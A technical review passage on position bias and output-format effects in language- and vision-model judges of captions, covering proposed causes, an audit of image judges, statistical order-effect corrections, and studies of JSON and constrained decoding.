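Swapping the order of two captions can show that a judge's verdict depends on position, but not why. The two main causes researchers have proposed are the way language models process text and the labels, such as "A" or "Caption 1", that a judge uses to name its choice. The cause matters when choosing a correction, because new labels would remove a preference for "A" but not a preference for whichever caption comes first.

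### Attention, position encodings and labels

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the bias to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Most operations in a transformer treat a piece of text the same way wherever it appears. Only attention and position encoding depend on order. Attention lets each token draw information from other tokens, but in most language models it is causal, which means that tokens can't draw on later ones. A judge can therefore use Caption 1 when processing Caption 2, but not the reverse. Position encoding supplies the distance between tokens, and the most common kind, rotary position encoding, tends to give distant tokens less weight.

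To separate the effects of causal attention and rotary position encoding, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. They then repeated the test with attention between documents switched off, so only the position encoding could favour one position over another. They concluded that causal attention generally favours distant, earlier content and that rotary encoding favours nearby, later content.

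If this is right, almost every judge should be sensitive to order, whatever the labels. The direction of the bias should depend on which of the two pulls is stronger in each model, which fits the mixed directions Shi and colleagues found. But the theory doesn't predict which position a particular judge will favor.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, argue for the other cause. They tested 20 language models on multiple-choice questions. When each letter was correct equally often, Llama-30B answered A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

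Normally A is both a label and the first position, so the researchers ran two further tests. In one they shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C. In the other they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its answer. For each letter, they calculated the share of correct answers the model found, and they used the standard deviation of these shares to measure the bias. For GPT-3.5 on the MMLU benchmark, this was 5.5 percentage points with the normal letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. If the bias came from position, shuffling should have largely removed the differences between letters, but it did not. The researchers attribute the bias to what they call token bias, a tendency to give certain label tokens a higher probability before the content of the options has any effect.

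Removing the letters also changed how the models answered, which weakens the comparison somewhat. Some models, including Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, remained clearly biased without the letters. Still, labels similarly affected Claude-v1 as a judge, whose apparent preference for the first answer reversed when the MT-Bench study renamed "Assistant A".

Giving the judge unfamiliar labels would help distinguish the two theories. Token bias should disappear or shift to one of the new labels regardless of its position, whereas a bias that comes from attention and position encoding should still favor the same position.

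### An audit of judges that choose among images

In October 2026, Seo ran this test on VLMs that choose among generated images (*When the Judge Acts*). The judges compared three or four images at a time rather than two captions, so the percentages do not apply to caption judges. The experiment is still the most direct test of the two theories on models that process images.

Seo used 300 requests for culturally specific scenes, 30 from each of ten countries, with images from up to four generators. People had already rated how well each image matched its request. The main judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, received each request with its images labelled A to D and returned its choice and a full ranking in JSON. Seo rotated the images to create three orders per request, for 900 calls in all, and set the model to always take its most probable next token, so changes between orders were not due to random sampling.

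A judge without position bias would choose the first image in 27.8% of calls, since a third of the requests had three images and the rest had four. The 4B judge chose it in 48.8%, and its choice changed with the order on 59.7% of requests. In one case, a Chilean family lunch, it picked the first image in all three orders, so the human rating of the chosen image was 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 out of 1, depending on the order.

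Seo then tested three changes to the setup. One version asked only for the choice, in case the ranking had primed the judge to begin with A. Another replaced the letters with two-character codes that had no natural order. The third used a larger model from the same family, with 8 billion parameters. That model ran with its weights compressed to 8 bits, so Seo also ran the 4B model with 8-bit weights as a control.

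| Judge | First image chosen | Choice changed with order |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, main setup | 48.8% | 59.7% |
| 4B, choice only | 44.8% | 54.0% |
| 4B, opaque codes | 51.8% | 62.7% |
| 4B, 8-bit weights | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| 8B, 8-bit weights | 27.3% | 43.0% |

Using the codes did not weaken the preference, so token bias cannot explain it in this judge. The output format explains at most a small part of it. The remaining explanation is a preference for the position itself, as the attention theory predicts.

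The result for the 8B judge is harder to explain with either theory. Models of one family usually share a basic design, yet this one had almost no overall preference for the first image. The design probably makes an order effect possible, while training and model size determine how strong it is. Order still affected the 8B judge's choice, which changed on 43% of requests. It may favour the first image on one request and the last on another, so that the effects cancel out in a count of first-position wins.

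The 4B judge also responded to more than position. Across all three orders, it chose images from the generator with the best human ratings in 57.9% of calls, about twice the rate expected by chance. Its choices changed only slightly more often when the candidates had similar ratings, on 62.8% of requests in the group with the smallest gap between best and worst image and 53.6% in the group with the largest. Closeness between candidates mattered more in Shi and colleagues' data.

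*Logit-Attention Divergence* (Xian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the stage at which position bias arises inside VLMs. The models had to choose which of several images matched a COCO caption, whereas a caption judge chooses between captions for one image. With eight images, LLaVA-OneVision chose the seventh 49% of the time and never chose the fourth. In a sample of five cases, the model's attention was strongest on the correct image, but it gave the highest output score to an adjacent one. The researchers conclude that the model often identifies the right image internally but fails to select it when it forms the answer.

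A correction based on this estimates the bias from five examples and adjusts it for each new case according to the model's attention. It raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 67.5% to 98.7% with four randomly chosen images, but only from 49.6% to 71.1% with four similar ones. Attention alone is not a reliable guide to the right answer, since choosing the image with the most attention gave only 42.4% accuracy on the similar images. Comparing two good captions of one photograph is closer to the test with similar images, where the model still made many errors after the correction.

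### The order-effect model

A statistical correction can work without knowing the cause. Zhang and colleagues split the log-odds of a verdict on two news summaries into quality and position, and the same split extends the Bradley-Terry model. Quality is the difference between the captions' scores, s_i − s_j, and position is a fixed bonus b for whichever caption comes first:

logit P(i wins when shown first) = s_i − s_j + b

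Here logit P is the log-odds. When i comes second, j receives the bonus, so

logit P(i wins when shown second) = s_i − s_j − b

A negative b means the judge favours the second position. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this model with a separate b for each judge. Zhang and colleagues estimated b at −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When b is −2.35, the first of two equally good summaries has only about a 9% chance of winning.

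For example, if the quality gap is 0.4 in favour of caption i and the position bias b is 1.0, i has log-odds of 1.4 when it comes first and wins 80.2% of the time. When it comes second, its log-odds are −0.6 and it wins 35.4% of the time. The average of these probabilities is 57.8%. Without position bias, i would win 59.9% of the time, so averaging the probabilities moves the result towards 50%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (1.4 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.4, which is the quality gap.

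The averages differ because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. The bonus raises i's chance by 20.3 points when i is first but lowers it by 24.5 points when i is second, so the two changes don't cancel. Cai and colleagues prove that averaged probabilities always lie closer to 50% than the unbiased ones, unless b or the quality gap is zero. They also prove that the better caption's averaged probability stays above 50%.

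*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives a simple formula for the loss. Averaging over both orders multiplies a small quality gap by about 1 − D², where D is the difference between the first and second positions' chances of winning when the candidates are equally good. When b is 1.0, the first position wins 73.1% of equal pairs and the second wins 26.9%, so D is 0.46 and about 79% of the gap remains. If a judge picks the first of two equal captions 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and only 36% remains.

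For a ranking by a single judge, this shrinkage mainly means that more images are needed to establish the gaps. Larger gaps shrink proportionally a little less than small ones, so the averaged results no longer fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, averaging with a b of 1.0 reduces each lead to 0.80 but A's lead over C to 1.67, where the model would require 1.60.

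The shrinkage from averaging both orders can be more misleading when there are several judges. Some ranking methods estimate how strongly each judge responds to quality and weight the judges accordingly. A judge with a strong position bias then appears barely able to tell good answers from bad ones. Liu and colleagues found that averaging left Llama 4 Scout with 54% of the sensitivity estimated by a statistical model with an order term, though the median across 15 judges was 93%.

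The same model covers token bias. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues correct their multiple-choice results with PriDe, a method that treats the observed probability of an answer as proportional to a prior for its label times the language model's belief in the answer's content. With only two options, taking log-odds turns this product into a sum, in which b is the logarithm of the ratio between the two priors. If "Caption 1" always comes first, b includes both the preference for the label and the preference for the position, and a correction doesn't need to separate them.

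### What the corrections cost and what they lose

Telling the judge to ignore order is the simplest correction, and it made results worse in two studies. When Zheng, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, its imbalance on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. A similar instruction lowered accuracy for all three VLMs that Xian and colleagues tested with randomly chosen images, and LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 50.5%.

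The following table shows the results of the other remedies for the pair with a gap of 0.4 and a b of 1.0, assuming that the gap is the same for every image and that the verdicts in the two orders are independent. Without position bias, caption i would win 59.9% of comparisons.

| Remedy | Judge calls | Result for caption i | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 per pair | 57.8% on average | Single verdicts still depend on position |
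| Both orders, disagreement as a tie | 2 per pair | 57.8%, with 58.8% ties | Most pairs have no winner |
| Averaging probabilities | 2 per pair | 57.8% | About a fifth of the quality gap |
| Averaging log-odds | 2 per pair | 59.9% | Needs reliable probabilities |
| Voting over both orders | 2 per pair | Same as the tie rule | Two votes can split |
| Unanimous verdicts only | 2 per pair | 69.0% of the pairs kept | 58.8% of the pairs |
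| Estimated order term | 1 per pair, in mixed orders | 59.9% | Relies on a constant b |
| Training for consistency | 1 per pair, after training | Depends on the training | Needs training data and access to the model |
| Pointwise scoring | 1 per caption | No pairwise result | Direct comparison |

Randomising the order requires no additional computation and prevents position from favouring one model across a whole benchmark. Assigning each order to exactly half of the images is slightly better. In the example with 200 images, it reduces the standard error of the win rate from 3.5 to 3.1 percentage points, because each model then appears first exactly as often as second. Neither method makes individual verdicts reliable.

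Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments but shows which verdicts depend on order. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), an evaluation of text answers with GPT-5.1 as judge, does this and records a win only when both orders agree. If a disagreement counts as half a win for each side, the expected win rate equals the average of the win probabilities in the two orders, so the tie rule shrinks the quality gap just as averaging does.

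Averaging log-odds avoids the shrinkage, but it needs the probability of each verdict, which not every commercial model provides. It also fails when a judge gives a caption a probability of 100% in one order, because the log-odds are then infinite whatever the judge answers in the other. Judges that reason before answering may often come close to this, since the reasoning has usually settled the verdict. *Who can we trust?* describes a related problem with raw probabilities. If a judge sees captions i and j in both orders, and j's probability of winning each call is one minus i's, then the probability that i wins when shown first and the probability that j wins when shown first should add up to 1. Under position bias they do not, so the probabilities need correcting before a Bradley-Terry fit.

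### Voting and discarding

With two captions there are only two orders, so a vote across them can only be unanimous or split. Repeating one order and taking the majority would be a mistake because it can widen the gap between positions. In the example, a majority of five independent runs would give i the win 94% of the time when it comes first and 24% when it comes second, increasing the gap from 45 to 70 percentage points.

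Voting across different orders helps. In Seo's audit, the 4B judge's chosen images beat a random choice by 0.039 on the rating scale from 0 to 1. A vote over three orders raised this to 0.065 but took about three times as long. Picking the image with the highest CLIP similarity to the request, a method that order cannot affect, beat a random choice by 0.069.

Keeping only unanimous decisions had a larger effect. The 4B judge chose the same image in all three orders on 121 of the 300 requests, and its gain on those was 0.141. On the other 179, its choices were slightly worse than random, with a gain of −0.030. The images in the kept requests differed more in quality, which left more room for error, so those requests were not obviously easier.

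The same rule was mostly wasteful for the 8B judge. It kept 57% of requests with a gain of 0.118, but the judge also gained 0.068 on the requests the rule rejected. Someone who adopted the rule because it worked for the smaller model would have discarded many good decisions. Checking the discarded verdicts against some human votes would reveal this.

Keeping only unanimous verdicts also causes a problem when the aim is to rank captioning models. In the order-effect model, the log-odds among unanimous verdicts are twice the quality gap, because b cancels out. In the example they are 0.8, which corresponds to the 69.0% in the table. Halving the log-odds recovers the gap if the gap is the same for every image. In practice the gap varies, and verdicts are more often unanimous for images where one caption is clearly better, so the rule tends to discard close comparisons.

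### Estimating the order term

A program can estimate b together with the models' scores instead of running every pair twice. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that fitting such a statistical model takes negligible computing power compared with a round of judging.

Estimating b requires comparisons in suitable orders, though. Suppose every new model's caption comes first and a fixed baseline's caption comes second. Raising both b and the baseline's score by one point would then leave every predicted win rate unchanged, so the data cannot separate b from the baseline's score. Showing some pairs in both orders solves this. Cai and colleagues prove that certain loops of comparisons, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, also suffice, even if each pair appears in only one order.

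DIAL, a method from September 2026, estimates an order term for each judge, combines the corrected scores of several judges, and then adjusts the result with a limited number of human votes. It was tested on more than 410,000 verdicts by 21 judges on text answers. One deliberately difficult test used five order-sensitive judges, swapped only 5% of the comparisons and added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position. In that test, a ranking that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while the versions with an order term remained stable.

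Liu and colleagues tested an order term on 65,208 verdicts from four datasets of text answers. It reduced the error in predicting unseen verdicts (log loss) by 14% to 23%. On MT-Bench, it also moved GPT-4 above Claude-v1 into first place, which matched the ranking from human votes. The error in predicting individual human votes fell by only about 1.5%, from 0.5687 to 0.5604, so the order term mostly explained the judges' own behaviour.

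The main weakness of this correction is that it uses the same order term, b, for every pair. The 8B image judge's choices often changed with the order, but its b would be near zero, so an order term would not correct them. Xian and colleagues found that the bias in their image-matching task shifted with the position of the correct image. PriDe, which uses one fixed correction, raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy by 12 points but LLaVA-OneVision's only from 67.5% to 68.0%. A judge's bias can also change with the task, so an order term for caption judges should be estimated from caption comparisons.

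### Changing the judge

Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose to remove the cause of position bias. Their method, PINE, lets the tokens of both candidates attend to each other and replaces the original order with one based on the model's attention scores. It requires no training, and the researchers prove that the order of the candidates can no longer affect the output. On pairs of reasoning answers, it improved judges by 8 to 10 percentage points. PINE needs access to the model's internal computation, so it works only with open models. Each caption must also keep the same label in both orders, because changing "Caption 1" to "Caption 2" changes the text itself, and the judge could still favor one label.

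Another option is to train a judge to be consistent. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) applies this method to Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The judge first learns from worked examples with explicit criteria. It then learns to prefer judgments unaffected by order, length and formatting over judgments influenced by them. In the last stage, it receives a reward when its pairwise verdicts agree with the scores for the individual answers.

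Training raised the 8B version's agreement with human labels from 69.6% to 76.8% on a set of text answers, and from 73.2% to 78.1% on the COCO part of a benchmark for VLM judges. After training, its pairwise verdicts matched its separate scores in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6%. None of these figures measures position bias, and Yang and colleagues report no order-swap test. Leaving out the stage aimed at order, length and formatting lowered agreement on the human-labelled set by only 1.1 points. The preferred judgments in that stage came from a stronger model, so the trained judge could have inherited some of that model's biases.

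Pointwise scoring avoids position bias because the judge sees one caption at a time. It also needs far fewer calls, but the judge no longer compares the captions directly. GPT-4o matched fewer of the CapArena votes when it scored captions separately than when it compared them in pairs, although LLaVA-Critic-72B did well with separate scoring.

Pointwise scoring can also have an order effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) showed this for prompts that list the possible scores with a description of each, which makes scoring a multiple-choice question. The researchers had six open models score text answers, stories and summaries, and rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each place. With five scores, an unbiased judge would choose each place 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the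 first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite, choosing the first place 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was almost even.

Changing the order of the score options gave a different top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over several random orders reduced this bias, and for the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave. Averaging improved agreement with human ratings mainly for the judges with a strong bias. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria mattered too. A prompt like CLAIR's, which lists neither score options nor criteria, avoids both effects.

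### Consistent verdicts that are wrong

Swapping two captions cannot reveal a judge's preference for their length, style or errors, because these move with the captions. Suppose that the short sofa caption is better by 0.4 because the long one invents a water bowl. The judge overlooks the error, adds 0.9 for the long caption's extra detail, and has a position bias b of 0.3 towards the first caption. The short caption's log-odds are then 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.2 when it comes first and 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.8 when it comes second, so the long caption is more likely to win in both orders. Averaging the log-odds removes b completely but leaves −0.5, which still favours the wrong caption.

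Seo's audit includes real cases of this kind. Even when the 4B judge chose the same image in all three orders, people had rated that image below the average of the available images on 16.5% of requests.

Agreement between two judges can be even less informative when both favour early positions, because they can agree without either having recognised the better image. Seo's 4B judge favoured early positions, and so did a weaker judge, SmolVLM2, which chose one of the first two 93.3% of the time. On the 59 requests where both made the same choice, the 4B judge did worse than random, with a loss of 0.060. Where they disagreed, it gained 0.064. Agreement with CLIP, whose choices do not depend on order, was a much better sign, with a gain of 0.099.

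A preference for length or style is harder to correct than a preference for position. A researcher can swap the order of two captions without altering them, but making a caption longer changes what it says. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparisons alone therefore cannot separate quality from a judge's preference for a certain presentation, and recommends checking each judge and task against a few trusted labels. In its tests of 15 judges, the preference for long answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones.

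The human votes in DIAL serve a similar purpose, since Cai and colleagues treat removing position bias and agreeing with people as separate problems. On Chatbot Arena data, their method produced rankings close to those from held-out human votes, even with fewer than 800 votes for the adjustment. With so few votes, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the human data alone did not always give a finite solution.

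## Experiments that change the required output format

Every correction for position bias uses verdicts that a program has extracted from the judge's replies. Researchers prescribe an output format to make this extraction easier. The format can also affect the verdict, because it determines how much the judge writes before giving one.

### Four ways to get a verdict a program can read

The prompt for the two sofa captions asks for free text that ends with a marker, the "Verdict" line, but the judge can still omit or reword that line.

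A JSON instruction is a request in the prompt for a reply in JSON, and it usually lists the field names. A model can fail to follow it. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put the requested JSON object somewhere in the reply, but only a few consistently returned it with no other text.

JSON mode is a setting in a model provider's API that is supposed to produce valid JSON, though not necessarily with the right fields. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) assumed in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that it works by blocking invalid tokens. In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from the company behind the structured-output library Outlines, Kurt says it relies on training instead and argues that it guarantees nothing about the result.

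Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given schema. Castillo notes in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* that people use "structured outputs" for anything from a prompt instruction to constrained decoding, although only constrained decoding guarantees that the output fits the schema. Two papers that report using structured outputs may therefore have used quite different methods.

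### A constrained verdict, token by token

An example schema has a "reason" field, which can hold any text, followed by a "verdict" field, which must be A, B or tie. Ayyagari used the same design but named the first field "explanation". Caption A is the short sofa caption, and caption B is the long one with the invented water bowl.

| Output so far | What the schema allows next | What is left to the judge |
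|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `{"reason": "` | Nothing |
| `{"reason": "` | Any text, or a closing quotation mark | The explanation |
| `{"reason": "B adds a bowl that is not there` | More text, or a closing quotation mark | When to stop |
| `{"reason": "B adds a bowl that is not there"` | `, "verdict": "` | Nothing |
| `{"reason": "B adds a bowl that is not there", "verdict": "` | `A`, `B` or `tie` | The verdict |
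| The same, followed by `A` | `"}` | Nothing |

Before generating each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives 72% to A, 15% to B, 3% to tie and 10% to everything else, such as "Caption" or "Neither", when it reaches the verdict. After rescaling, A has 80%, B has 16.7% and tie has 3.3%.

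In *CLAIR_A*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) used the Outlines library to adapt CLAIR to captions of sounds. They explain that Outlines works out in advance which tokens are valid at each stage of the format, so generation needs only one look-up per token. Testing candidate tokens one at a time until a valid one turned up would be slow because the vocabulary is so large.

A format constraint can apply to only part of a reply. Red Hat (2025) describes a feature of vLLM, a program for running open models, that lets a model write free text, switch to a fixed structure and then return to free text. A judge could therefore reason in ordinary sentences and then give its verdict in the required format.

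But a valid verdict doesn't show whether the judge would otherwise have written something else. Suppose the model had given a probability of 90% to words such as "Neither", and only 6% to A, 3% to B and 1% to tie. Rescaling the last three gives 60%, 30% and 10%, so A is again the most likely output. The saved reply would look the same as one from a judge that clearly preferred A.

The schema also does not require the reason to support the verdict. A model can praise caption B in the "reason" field and then choose A, or it can give a one-word reason. The schema does not ensure that the reply ends, either. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports abandoning constrained decoding because the model sometimes produced line breaks, which the format permitted, until it ran out of tokens.

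Finally, the API may not apply the schema at all. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), none of 20 test outputs followed a schema passed through one field of a batch API, but all 20 did when the schema was passed through another documented field. Outputs containing only a score had looked correct with either field, so the researchers noticed the error only when they asked for nested fields.

### When the verdict comes first

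If the schema lists "verdict" before "reason", the judge has to choose before it has written any comparison of the captions, as in CLAIR and in Laskar and colleagues' chart test. The prompt by Wu and colleagues also lists the score before the reason, so constrained decoding guarantees that the judge outputs a number, but not that it writes any reasoning first.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested what can happen when a judge has to choose immediately. Five open models with up to 8 billion parameters compared two text answers in both orders, and the prompt asked for a single character. The researchers read each verdict in two ways. The forced reading was whichever of the two labels had the higher probability as the first token, even if the model was about to write something else. For the other reading, they let the model write up to 500 tokens,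 or 1,500 if necessary, and extracted its conclusion.

The two Llama and Phi models almost always began their replies with a label, but the three Qwen3 models often began with something else, typically an analysis. They did so in at least one of the two replies on 12% to 49% of pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with many technical questions, for a total of 924 pairs across five test conditions. When the order of the answers was swapped, the forced verdict changed from one answer to the other on 829 of these pairs (89.7%), compared with 47.5% for the written conclusions. On 827 of the 829, the forced verdict favored whichever answer came first.

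With two possible verdicts, random guessing would change the winner on half of the pairs when the order is swapped, so the written conclusions were no more consistent than guesses. Letting the model write mainly removed its bias towards the first position and did not help it find the better answer. A judge that picks the first answer in both orders is right exactly once, so it averages 50%, as guessing does. This explains why the accuracy of the two readings differed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions. However, a judge that favours the first position would still badly distort a ranking that always shows one model's caption first.

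The choice of labels mattered as well. For Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench, Villuri and colleagues report these figures:

| Labels | Began with a label in both orders | Forced verdict changed after a swap | Verdict changed when the model could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |
| A and B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| 1 and 2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |

In the last column, the researchers used the written conclusion only where the model had not begun with a label. Replacing X and Y with 1 and 2 increased inconsistency by 27 points, more than the forced reading did with any of the labels, so comparisons of formats need to keep the labels the same. The numbered captions in the sofa prompt may not be a good choice, at least for this model.

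A JSON schema with the verdict first is close to the forced reading, but not identical. The judge writes `{"verdict": "` before choosing a label, and those characters may make a label a more natural continuation. Villuri and colleagues mention starting the reply for the model as a plausible remedy, but they did not test it. They also switched off the Qwen3 models' separate reasoning stage, so their results apply to judges that answer without one.

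The fields can end up in the wrong order by accident. When Tam and colleagues used JSON mode with GPT-3.5 Turbo on a word puzzle, every reply put the answer before the reason. A program that reads the fields by name would not reveal this, because it retrieves the same values in either order. PyData's *Let Me Structure Freely?* (2025), the summary of a talk about Khan Academy's AI tutor, traces many problems with structured output to the order of entries in Python dictionaries. It also says that OpenAI, Claude, vLLM and other services and tools handle structured replies differently. The safest check is to read some raw replies from the exact setup that will produce the ranking.

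### Judges that reason before the visible reply

The order of the JSON fields should matter less when a judge reasons before its visible reply, as GPT-5.1 did for Girrbach and colleagues. Such a judge may have compared the captions in detail before writing its verdict, even if the verdict is the first field.

Some evidence suggests that this hidden reasoning helps more than a "reason" field. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) had open models assign school grades or other reading levels to texts, with constrained decoding to keep the labels valid. They measured agreement with human labels by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement. Two models with a built-in reasoning stage gained an average of 0.186 when they used it instead of answering directly. Two models without one wrote an analysis in a JSON field before the label, and their agreement fell by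 0.027. Moving the analysis to a separate call doubled the cost and did not improve agreement either.

These were different models, so part of the contrast may come from the models rather than the kind of reasoning. Still, the two models without a reasoning stage used the recommended field order and gained nothing from it. Putting the "reason" field first lets the judge compare the captions, but a model not trained to reason may use it poorly.

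*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning made verdicts more consistent under every kind of bias tested, including when the order of the answers was swapped. On a set of difficult chat answers, consistency rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the bias.

Other experiments found no benefit. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as correct or incorrect and return the verdict in JSON. Reducing the reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency. But each judge received the correct answer, and average accuracy was 96.5%, which left little room for improvement. Comparing two long captions with a photograph is probably harder.

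The hidden reasoning also uses up tokens. In *SLMJury* (2026), models that always reason first used up a 10-token limit before giving a verdict. A limit that is enough for a one-word verdict can be far too low for these judges, even with constrained decoding. None of these studies varied the order of the JSON fields for a judge that reasons first, so it is uncertain how much the order still matters for such judges.

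### The dispute over accuracy

Most of the debate about whether required output formats make models less accurate concerns mathematics and puzzles. Tam and colleagues tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. They compared free text with two JSON instructions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One instruction only asked for JSON, and the other also specified the fields. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the models.

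| Model | Free text | JSON instruction | JSON instruction with a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 86.99% to 23.44% is the most striking result in the paper, but it is hard to interpret. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 22.9 points across prompts with slightly different wording. The paper also reports a 60% parsing error rate for this model's JSON on GSM8K. If that rate covers the same replies, the model answered about 59% of the readable ones correctly (23.44 out of 39.93). That is still a large drop from 86.99%, but much of the reported fall would come from broken JSON rather than worse mathematics.

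Parsing errors cannot explain all the differences in accuracy between formats, since GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no such errors. When models answered in free text and converted the answer to the required format in a second step, accuracy was nearly the same as for free text alone. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented some errors on these tasks.

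Kurt repeated the three reasoning tasks with Llama-3-8B but changed several parts of the setup. The original JSON-mode prompt for the word puzzle told the model to use a tool, but did not describe the tool or mention JSON. Kurt's prompt showed the required fields and a worked example in the same format, with the reasoning before the answer. Kurt used this prompt both with and without constrained decoding.

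| Task | Without constraint | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77% | 78% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt also showed how much the method of extracting answers could affect the results. The original researchers had used a second language model to extract them, which gave an accuracy of 57% on one set of saved replies to the letter puzzle. On the same replies, a strict search pattern gave 35% and a more flexible one gave 61%.

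The reply makes a good case that poor prompts caused much of the loss in JSON mode. Its claim that constrained decoding improves accuracy is weaker, because the test covered one small model and the four-point gain on the letter puzzle amounts to six of 150 questions. The constraint also required exactly four capital letters, which ruled out some wrong answers. A schema for comparing captions cannot rule out wrong verdicts this way, since A, B and tie are all possible for every pair. Kurt's company also develops the constrained decoding software.

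The question remained open after the reply. In Castillo's tests, Gemini tracked swapped objects correctly in 97.15% of cases when it answered in free text but in only 86.18% with a JSON schema.

### Light formats and long schemas

Fan (2026) proposes an explanation for these mixed results in *Capacity, Not Format*: a required format does little harm when a task is easy for the model, and more when the task is already near the limit of what the model can do. Fan tested four models on 100 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% in free text and 51% in JSON mode, a drop that could be due to chance. It solved only 34% when the prompt included a 1,774-character schema.

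The long JSON schema required the known values, the approach, the steps and a verification of each step. To test whether these extra demands caused the drop in accuracy, Fan wrote a second prompt that required the same content in ordinary prose. Averaged over three runs, GPT-4o-mini solved 62.3% of problems with the short free-text prompt, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with the long schema. The extra content therefore accounted for about 9 percentage points of the loss and the JSON format for about 19.

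A short schema with one reasoning field and one answer field barely lowered accuracy, to 58.3% from 59.0% for free text in the same batch, and GPT-4o did slightly better with it. But when the schema had room only for the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 17.0%. GPT-4o-mini did worst, at 10%, when the API forced it to call a function, which means filling in prescribed fields instead of writing a reply. In practice, it then wrote no reasoning. When GPT-4o-mini reasoned freely and converted its solution to JSON afterwards, it recovered 87% of the accuracy it had lost with the long schema.

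Claude Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy with the long schema mostly because its replies were cut off. Its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, but 49% of its replies had hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, accuracy recovered to 84.0%. The same problem could easily occur with captions, because a judge that lists every detail of two long captions in JSON may run out of tokens before it gives a verdict.

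Fan's evidence that strong models are unaffected is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the long schema in one batch but 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, but the model's results with free text and shorter schemas stayed stable. A more capable model, Opus 4.7, lost 5.3 points on a set of harder competition problems, though this could be due to chance. The loss shrank to 2.3 points with extended reasoning on.

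The study did not test constrained decoding, and its largest effects were in mathematics. Each step of a mathematics problem depends on the previous ones, so an interruption or an omitted step can make the answer wrong. A caption judge can check the dog, the laptop and the blanket separately and then choose among three verdicts. This task is closer to the classification tasks on which Tam and colleagues often saw gains. On multiple-choice questions, Fan found that the long schema raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 15 points in law but lowered it by 13 in physics. Fan suggests that the schema helped in law because it made the model examine each option in turn, as a caption judge should.

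The output format may still matter for caption judges, which have to look for small errors in two long texts. GPT-4o-mini lost 19.3 points with the long schema across the law, physics and philosophy questions. Format can also shift a judge's preferences, for instance towards the caption with fewer listed errors, without clearly making the judge more or less accurate.

### Reason first or score first

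Experiments on judges are more relevant, though most use scores for text. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had four GPT models rate 25 sets of dialogues on a scale from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems). The JSON output contained a score and reasons, and the researchers varied which came first. One GPT-4 version averaged 5.34 when the reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first. A later version averaged 7.54 and 7.69 respectively, so the order made hardly any difference.

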